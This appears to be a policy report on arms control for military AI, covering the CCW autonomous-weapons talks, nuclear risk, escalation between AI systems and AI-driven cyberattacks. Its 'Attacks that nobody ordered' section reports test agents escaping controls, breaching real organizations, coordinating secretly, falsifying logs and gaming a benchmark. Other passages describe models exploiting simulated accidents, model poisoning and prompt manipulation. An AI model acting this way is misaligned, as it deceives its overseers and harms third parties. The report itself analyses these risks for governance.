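The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and works through separate protocols, including one on mines and another that bans blinding lasers. Since the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block a new protocol.

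The parties had asked a group of government experts in 2023, in a mandate that the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) quotes, to prepare elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding its legal status. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, which takes place every five years. They had several proposals for the next step:

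| Who proposed it | Task | Time | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | Negotiate a protocol | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Not reported | Open |
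| United States | Hold talks towards an agreement | Five years | Non-binding |
| **What the conference decided** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years | Open |

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament talks, describes the joint plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) and Schialer's proposal in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Straits Times reported the other two proposals in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

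The conference ended early on 21 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and never accepted the word "negotiate". The experts are now to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not ban or restrict any weapon, and disputes over procedure kept it from reviewing how well states carry out the existing convention.

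Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also compared it to a glass that is half full or half empty, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). There is some reason for optimism, because the experts will now draft the instrument itself instead of only listing its elements, and a binding result, which the US proposal would have ruled out, is still possible. But Russia or the United States can still block the draft in 2028, or insist that it be voluntary.

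A majority of states could write their own treaty outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and more than 160 joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 five European countries, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave the mine treaty because they thought they might need mines against Russia, which had never given them up. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the three largest military powers could still protect civilians in other wars and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would do little to prevent a war between those three.

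### What counts as human control

Military writers often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can stop an attack. When the ship's gun is in automatic mode, the captain is at best on the loop.

Diplomats and campaigners have used broader terms. "Meaningful human control" suggests that the person understands what the weapon will do and can prevent it, but leaves open how much understanding is enough. The experts in Geneva worked with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", or CAHJC. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that one delegation wanted to prohibit all unpredictable systems and any system that allows neither meaningful human control nor CAHJC. A 2023 Pentagon directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a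 commander exercises judgement when deploying the weapon but nobody does when it fires.

The words "context-appropriate" and "appropriate" make agreement easier because each government can decide for itself what they mean. Context matters, since a gun in mid-ocean needs less supervision than a drone over a city, but an agreement between rivals would have to list the contexts.

### A ban, or rules on use

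Most campaigners want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a protocol that prohibits some and regulates the rest. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position.

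The legal case for prohibition starts from the laws of war, which already require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack that would do civilians disproportionate harm. A commander who doesn't know where or when an autonomous weapon will strike can hardly weigh the harm to people nearby. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a death nobody intended or foresaw. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get such weapons if states don't prohibit them. A ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon, as states showed when they outlawed blinding lasers in 1995.

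The United States, Russia and Israel answer that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law does apply to autonomous weapons, but the Red Cross says it doesn't sufficiently address their specific risks. A better argument for regulation is that the danger depends heavily on how armed forces use the weapon. The ship's gun is fairly safe at sea but could be lethal in a harbour full of civilian aircraft and ferries. A ban on possession would also be hard to define, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Definition has been a problem in Geneva too, where China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In 2022 it described these as lethal machines that nobody can stop once they start and that learn to exceed what people expect of them, a definition that would cover hardly any real weapon.

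Armed forces object to both approaches if they involve human approval, because approval takes time. If 40 drones reach a base within one minute and an operator needs five seconds to judge each, the operator can deal with only 12. Jamming is a second problem. It can cut the link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target, but software can finish the attack without the link. Both problems are familiar in Ukraine, where media outlets have reported early use of fully autonomous weapons.

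The objection is convincing for defence against incoming missiles and drones, where an operator could approve fire at a whole group at once. It is much weaker for an attack on a bridge or a headquarters, which planners usually choose hours or days ahead. Moving targets such as tanks and ships fall in between, and a side that waits for approval to attack them may lose to one that doesn't. A mutual limit could help here, since neither side would fall behind if both waited, but each would have to trust the other not to change its software on the first day of a war. The United States plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will presumably make it less willing to restrict these weapons later.

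Even the strongest protocol proposed in Geneva would not address much of the danger of escalation, because humanitarian law protects people from unlawful attacks but doesn't keep states from fighting. An autonomous submarine that correctly identifies a Chinese destroyer and sinks it without hurting any civilians might comply with every proposed targeting rule and still start a war. Rivals would need a separate promise for crises and peacetime, for example that no autonomous weapon will fire first at another country's crewed ships or aircraft. Such a promise would not restrict missile defences, and a breach would be easier to notice than most, even if its cause was hard to determine.

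### Nuclear arms after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, the same week as the A Coruña summit. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump rejected President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. Trump's Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, wanted arms control to include China.

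The loss of the treaty makes AI in early warning and targeting more dangerous. Inspections and data exchanges gave each side information about the other's forces that did not depend on interpreting satellite images. Without them, planners have to rely more on intelligence, and probably on the software that sorts it. They may also fear that AI will help a rival find their mobile launchers and submarines. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would still be almost impossible to carry out, which should reassure them. But a government that doubts this argument can build more warheads or prepare to launch on warning. Extra warheads would make its forces harder to destroy, but could look to its rival like preparations for a first strike. Launching on warning would make the decision to launch depend entirely on the early-warning system.

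Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The rest of their four-point declaration concerned UN reform, petroleum products and the immunity of state officials. The declaration did not address AI. It also set out no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

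Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the promise of a dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient". China, Russia and the United States have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Michael Froman, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), judged that "optics took precedence over substance". One hopeful sign was that Xi's statement did not repeat China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it agrees to arms control with them. China and the United States had last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

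Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, which would be hard to agree on and would need checking. A written promise of human control over nuclear use would be a much easier first step. Britain, France and the United States made one in 2022, and China joined the United States in doing so in Lima, so the main task would be to get Russia to sign and to extend the promise to early warning.

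## How could conflict between AI systems themselves be limited?

Algorithmic warfare can take two forms. Rival AI systems may react to each other faster than people can intervene, or one side may corrupt the data or models on which the other relies. No treaty deals specifically with either. The closest precedent is probably the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships should behave near each other. Governments could adapt it to cover uncrewed craft.

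### Reactions faster than people can follow

Suppose two navies send autonomous patrol boats to a disputed reef. One boat turns to face anything that comes within a kilometre. The other treats such a turn as the start of an attack and switches on its targeting radar. The first boat's software classes that radar as hostile and opens fire. Both boats have done what their designers intended. Neither navy could have found the fault by testing its own boat, because the fault comes from how the two boats' software interacts, and each side keeps its software secret.

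Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, and investigators could reconstruct it to the second because exchanges record every trade. It began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
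| 2:32 to 2:45 | High-speed traders and others bought at first, but the price fell by 5.1%. The program sold about 35,000 contracts. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software halted E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
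| 3:08 | The E-mini was back near its earlier price, and so were most shares. |

Just before the halt, high-speed traders were mostly trading with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they traded 27,000 contracts within seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at each price ahead of slower traders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, so a fairly small share of trading was apparently enough to set off the crash in an already nervous market.

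US regulators then added more pauses. *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (Barr, 2010) reports that in June 2010 they decided to halt trading in any S&P 500 stock that fell 10% in five minutes. A year later they extended the rule to all other listed stocks. A single mistaken trade could trigger this halt, so in 2012 they approved a replacement, which is described in the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. It blocks trades outside a band around the stock's recent average price, and pauses the stock for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in one day. Before 2010, an exchange could stop trading in a stock while its competitors carried on. An earlier SEC bulletin explains that the new pauses apply to all American stock markets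 at once.

Wars have no equivalent of the exchange, whose software stopped buyers and sellers together without needing their consent. A commander can stop only his own side. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. And a falling price attracts people who can make money by buying, while hardly anyone profits from absorbing an attack. Two rivals that wanted a pause would have to build it into their own systems beforehand, and each would have to believe that the other had done so.

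### Corrupting a rival's data or models

The crash may also have involved deception. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with using software just before the crash to place thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Such orders mislead other traders' programs about how many people want to buy or sell.

A state could mislead a rival's military AI in a comparable way. It could tamper with the model's training data, alter the finished model, or show its sensors something the designers did not expect. The first two usually require breaking into a network, so limits on cyberattacks would address part of the problem. A corrupted model can behave normally in tests and fail only in the conditions its attacker chose. A state that discovers one corrupted model has reason to doubt all its others, and in a crisis it might use its weapons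 early for fear that they would soon stop working.

Accidental errors can look much like sabotage. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false AI-generated intelligence report brought the United States and China close to war in the spring, during the American operation against Iran. A government that suspected enemy sabotage behind every such error would make the next crisis worse.

It seems possible for rival states to agree not to tamper with the AI models they each use for nuclear early warning and command. They won't agree to a wider ban on deceiving each other's machines, because the laws of war have always allowed decoys and camouflage, and a dummy tank that fools a model is not very different from one that fools a pilot. Each side has a selfish reason to keep the narrower pledge, since a damaged warning system might report missiles that don't exist and the saboteur would be the likely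 target of the response. That reason wouldn't restrain a state that is planning to strike first and wants its rival's warning system to fail. Commanders would therefore still need a sealed copy of each model to compare with the one in use, and a source of warning that doesn't depend on AI.

### Do language models escalate?

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Armed forces are now trying out language models for analysis and planning, and researchers have tested what these models choose in imaginary crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used newer models.

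| Study | Models and set-up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a GPT-4 without safety training. Copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. | All five escalated, often suddenly. Nuclear use was rare. |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts and models played two moves of a US-China crisis with 21 possible actions. | Experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. |
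| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 329 turns in all. | Each model reached tactical nuclear use in 64% to 86% of its games. None ever made a concession. |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models answered multiple-choice questions on 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers in all. | In crises, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nuclear use in under 2%. |

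The last two results look very different, partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games of that length. That is still far below Payne's figures, so something in the games probably pushed the models to escalate. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

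Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Accidents happened in 86% of games. Models sometimes tried to exploit an accident, for example by reasoning that it would make them seem unpredictable to the opponent. This matters for any agreement that relies on one side admitting a mistake.

None of these figures predicts how often a deployed system would recommend an attack. Payne's games ended in victory or defeat, and the models received profiles of their leaders, one of whom was a risk-taker. Human players might also have escalated under those rules, but none took part. Lamparth and colleagues did include human players, and found that the models' aggressiveness depended on whether the models simulated a team's discussion or only named its actions. Jensen and colleagues gave their models no option to negotiate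 privately or ask for more information. When they repeated a sample of the crisis questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it 19% of the time. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and would probably use a newer model.

The experiments suggest that AI models behave inconsistently in simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of Payne's open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A military that tested it only without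 deadlines could easily have concluded that it was cautious.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying that a model won't escalate, and argues that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if armed forces deployed such models today. This is a strong objection to a treaty about how a model reasons, but a much weaker one to rules about where a boat goes and what it does there, because a rival can observe those things without seeing the software.

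### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep well clear of each other's ships, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Their officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit weapons and had no inspectors, but a crew could film a breach. Dangerous encounters became less common, but the agreement could not stop deliberate ones. In 1988, two Soviet ships rammed American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

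Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who study military technology, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. The United States and China could add an annex on uncrewed craft to the non-binding rules they agreed on in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would need substantial rewording to cover autonomous craft. It sets no fixed distance and leaves captains to judge what "well clear" means. Software would need a specific limit, such as 500 metres, which a rival could exploit by circling at 501. An annex for autonomous craft should therefore probably combine a minimum distance with a ban on repeated close approaches and a duty to give way to crewed ships. It should also set rules for craft that break down. In 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days.

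Commanders would have to load these rules into every craft before a patrol and answer for its conduct as if an officer had been aboard. They could not blame a software fault. They would also need recordings that they could share with the other side. The Millennium Project recommends that users of AGI keep a log, like a flight recorder, that investigators could use to reconstruct a decision. Navies would resist sharing anything that revealed how well their sensors work, but a record of where a craft went and when it fired would often be enough.

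### Marking and keep-out areas

Craft could be marked with lights or a radio signal so that a captain knows whether an approaching one has anyone aboard and whether a person is steering it. The captain could then judge whether a radio warning is likely to work. Commanders would have to give up some concealment in peacetime, though submarines would surely be an exception. A rival can't check whether a mark is right about who is steering, since the same boat may switch from remote piloting to autonomous operation within hours.

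Marking vehicles as uncrewed could also encourage attacks, because attackers would know that nobody would die, but it could make the response milder. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike at the last minute, and said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The parties could agree on keep-out areas where neither side would operate autonomous armed craft, either fixed around a naval base or moving with a group of ships. The distance would give people time to respond. A boat travelling at 40 knots needs about eight minutes to cross ten kilometres, which is long enough for an officer to look at it and call someone. Missiles are much too fast for that, so a ship would still need automatic defences against them.

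The commander would have to accept seeing less of the area, and program each craft to stop or turn back if jamming kept it from determining its position. Choosing the zones would be harder. China claims most of the South China Sea, and the United States would not accept a zone if doing so seemed to recognize that claim. Drawing zones around ships would avoid some of this trouble, as would a clause stating that no zone affects anyone's territorial rights.

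### Messages between AI systems

Two autonomous craft could also exchange messages directly. One could signal that it had lost contact with its operator and was turning away, and the other could hold its fire while it checked that the first was turning. Commanders would have to let their systems transmit to an enemy and would need a way to authenticate messages. Anyone who could forge a malfunction message could use it to bring an attacking craft close to its target.

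Payne's results suggest keeping such messages simple. Each model announced an intention before every action, and on average its actions matched its announcements about 70% of the time. Claude was reliable while the stakes were low, but once it was escalating towards nuclear use, it usually did more than it had announced. Messages are therefore most useful when the recipient can check them quickly, such as an announced turn that shows up on radar. They should also come from a short fixed list, because a language model could mistake an enemy's free text for instructions, which would let the enemy manipulate the model through a channel meant for safety.

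The Millennium Project also recommends that developers include software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected action. One participant in its survey warned that an attacker could also use an off switch, and suggested turning off individual modules instead. This warning applies even more to weapons. Commanders might reasonably let a rival's message make a craft hold fire or ask for a human operator, but none would let it shut the craft down.

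### Pauses before retaliation

An agreed pause would stop an automatic system from striking back for a set time. Suppose each side's system answers every shot with two more, five seconds later. A minute after one stray shot, the latest volley would be 4,096 shots, if the two sides had that much ammunition. If both sides had to wait a minute before each reply, only two shots would have been fired in response by then, and officers would have had time to ask what happened.

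The pause should not apply to defence. A ship could shoot down incoming missiles at once but would have to wait before firing at whatever launched them. Its commander would need enough defensive ammunition to last through the pause, and would have to spread out his forces so that one salvo could not destroy them all. A single radar reading should not be enough to end the pause, because it could be mistaken. The first stock-market halts had a similar defect, since one mistaken trade could trigger them.

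Many officers would object that whoever pauses first loses. Payne's games give them some support. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, largely because they learned that it would not respond. But GPT-5.2 held back throughout each game, whereas a pause lasts minutes and a full response can follow. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns, compared with seven for two copies of Claude. This suggests that restraint may be less of a disadvantage when both sides show it, although one game of each kind is weak evidence.

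The risk of waiting depends mostly on how likely the attack is to be real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet suffers 200 units of damage if it waits through a real attack and 100 if it fights a needless battle. Waiting is then better if the chance that the attack is real is below one in three. In peacetime, a report that a rival's drone has opened fire may well be an error or an isolated fault. During a war, the report is almost certainly true, and no commander would wait. An agreement should therefore cover peacetime and crises, and let the pause lapse once losses pass a set level. Losses should be added up over several days, because otherwise a rival could stay below that level by sinking one boat at a time.

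A pause before returning fire would still give a surprise attacker a few minutes, so it has to be shorter than the time a rival would need to do decisive damage. That may allow a minute or two at sea and no pause at all for a base within range of fast missiles. The agreement would at least spare commanders from having to be the first to pause, because both sides would set the delay in advance. Either side could secretly remove the delay with a software update, but small incidents would test compliance, since a boat that answered a stray shot within two seconds would reveal that its owner had removed it.

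## How could agreements limit cyberattacks carried out by AI?

Governments could declare some targets off limits, promise to stop AI agents that attack from their territory, and restrict access to the models that are best at hacking. They have had voluntary rules on state hacking since 2015, but those rules assume that someone decides to attack. In 2026 AI agents broke into several real organizations without being told to, and one developer took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

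### What AI can now do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost. The table also includes results on two easier ranges, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and results from a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

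| Test | Model | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (AISI, May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower (AISI, May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy (AISI, December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |
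| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 challenges |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 challenges |

The models earned their perfect scores on Zero Energy under favorable conditions. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, the network was small, and no security team was watching it. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

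OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. It scored only 38% on Irregular's challenges, which use real systems. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

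If models keep improving at their current pace, an agreement that defined dangerous models by a fixed test score would soon need a new test. AISI tracks progress by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Later models beat both trends, but the longest measurements are the least certain because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more.

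Human attackers are already using AI against governments. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes attacks that autumn on the European Commission, the British pensions department and a Canadian system for issuing export permits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, the NCSC said in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

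### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. According to VOA, nearly 700 of them took part in the attack and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs.

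The agents were trying to do well on a test. Fortune (2026) reports that they searched Hugging Face's data for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

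Both companies in that case were American, but Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal for Medicare, the country's public insurance scheme. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

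AISI had an incident too, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 test attempts, sometimes against real people and organizations, according to its finding quoted by Willison. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project while trying to reach its target through other people's software. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

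Newer models can behave worse than older ones. The Next Web reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack of this type in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for the simulations, so the public version should do this less often.

### Whose attack was it?

Suppose a bank in Shanghai finds an intruder that came through rented servers in Virginia. The intruder could be an American intelligence agency, an AI agent that escaped from an American company's test, a criminal gang, or a third country that wants China to blame the United States. China would want to retaliate against an intelligence agency, but if the intruder were an escaped AI agent, China would mainly need the company to shut it down.

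To identify an attacker, investigators usually compare its tools, servers, working hours and choice of target with those of known groups. AI makes most of these clues less useful. Agents can run at any hour, and their choice of target can be misleading. For example, an agent searching a company's private data for test answers could easily be mistaken for an industrial spy. Tools are also becoming a poor guide, because different groups use the same ones. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that investigators found ARTEX, an open-source program that runs attacks largely by itself, in the campaign against the European Commission. Microsoft then found hackers linked to China and to North Korea using it too.

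The best evidence about a runaway agent is the developer's record of what it did, which is in the suspected country. Handing over the record would not prove that country's government innocent, because a guilty government could forge it and blame a company. An innocent government may also give a wrong answer in good faith. If Hugging Face had been Chinese and Beijing had asked on 14 July whether an American developer was responsible, Washington could have wrongly said no, because OpenAI itself did not know. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September can only pass on what companies have found out.

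Even a correct answer may not settle who is responsible. Under customary international law, a state is generally responsible for its own officials and agencies, even when they exceed their instructions, but not for private companies it doesn't direct. AISI is part of the British government, so if Mythos 5 had succeeded in compromising a foreign company during AISI's test, that company's government could have argued that Britain had attacked it. If the same thing had happened during a test at Anthropic, which is a private company, it would have been the company's mistake.

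### The existing rules

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on every state to follow them. They are voluntary. Five matter most for AI agents:

| Norm | Difficulty with AI agents |
| --- | --- |
| Don't knowingly let anyone use your territory for wrongful cyber acts | A government can't know about an agent whose developer hasn't noticed it |
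| Don't intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure | Nobody may have intended what an agent does |
| Consider all relevant information before blaming a state | Much of it is with a company in the suspected country |
| Help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, on request | There is no deadline |
| Try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | A general-purpose model can write code for a hospital or attack one |

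The other six ask states to cooperate on security, exchange information about crime and terrorism, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, report vulnerabilities, and leave each other's emergency response teams alone.

A working group open to all UN members discussed how to apply the norms until July 2025, when it agreed to continue the work in a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum could add a norm on AI agents, but it decides by consensus, so a single government could block one, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Dumbacher notes that multinational enforcement is still pending.

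The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, will bind the states that join it once forty have ratified it. It requires them to criminalize hacking and to help each other collect electronic evidence, which could give a victim state a legal way to obtain an AI developer's records. China and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The crimes it covers require intent, so a developer whose AI agent escapes by mistake has probably not committed one.

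### The 2015 pledge between the United States and China

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The pledge didn't cover spying for national security. That was a large exception, since hackers whom US officials linked to China had recently stolen the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office.

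Nobody had the job of checking compliance, but private security companies could see some of what happened on their customers' networks. CrowdStrike reported attempts against seven American companies within three weeks, starting the day after the announcement. FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from or for China and, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), reported far fewer successful break-ins than before. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military and partly to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

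The pledge probably reinforced this decline but didn't cause most of it. Compliance began to weaken around 2017. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the pledge, and a month later US prosecutors charged two men with stealing technology on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

One reason was that the rule depended on motive. A stolen design for a jet engine can help an air force or a commercial manufacturer, so the theft alone doesn't prove a breach. China also had less to gain from restraint by 2018. It had made the promise while Washington was preparing sanctions over cyber theft, but by then the United States was putting tariffs on Chinese goods anyway. The regular talks, where officials could have discussed suspected violations, had also lapsed.

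An AI agreement based on this model would therefore work better if it prohibited particular acts, whatever the motive. Violations would also be harder to prove. FireEye could count break-ins by groups it recognized, but that would have been hard if criminals and several governments had all been using the same open-source agent.

### Spying and attack begin with the same access

The most important objection to any limit on cyberattacks is that an intruder who breaks in to read files can often delete them too. In 2020, Russian spies got into the networks of US government departments through an update to SolarWinds software. They seem only to have collected information, but they could probably have done damage. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that this ambiguity between spying and preparing an attack creates a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect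 itself make other states feel threatened.

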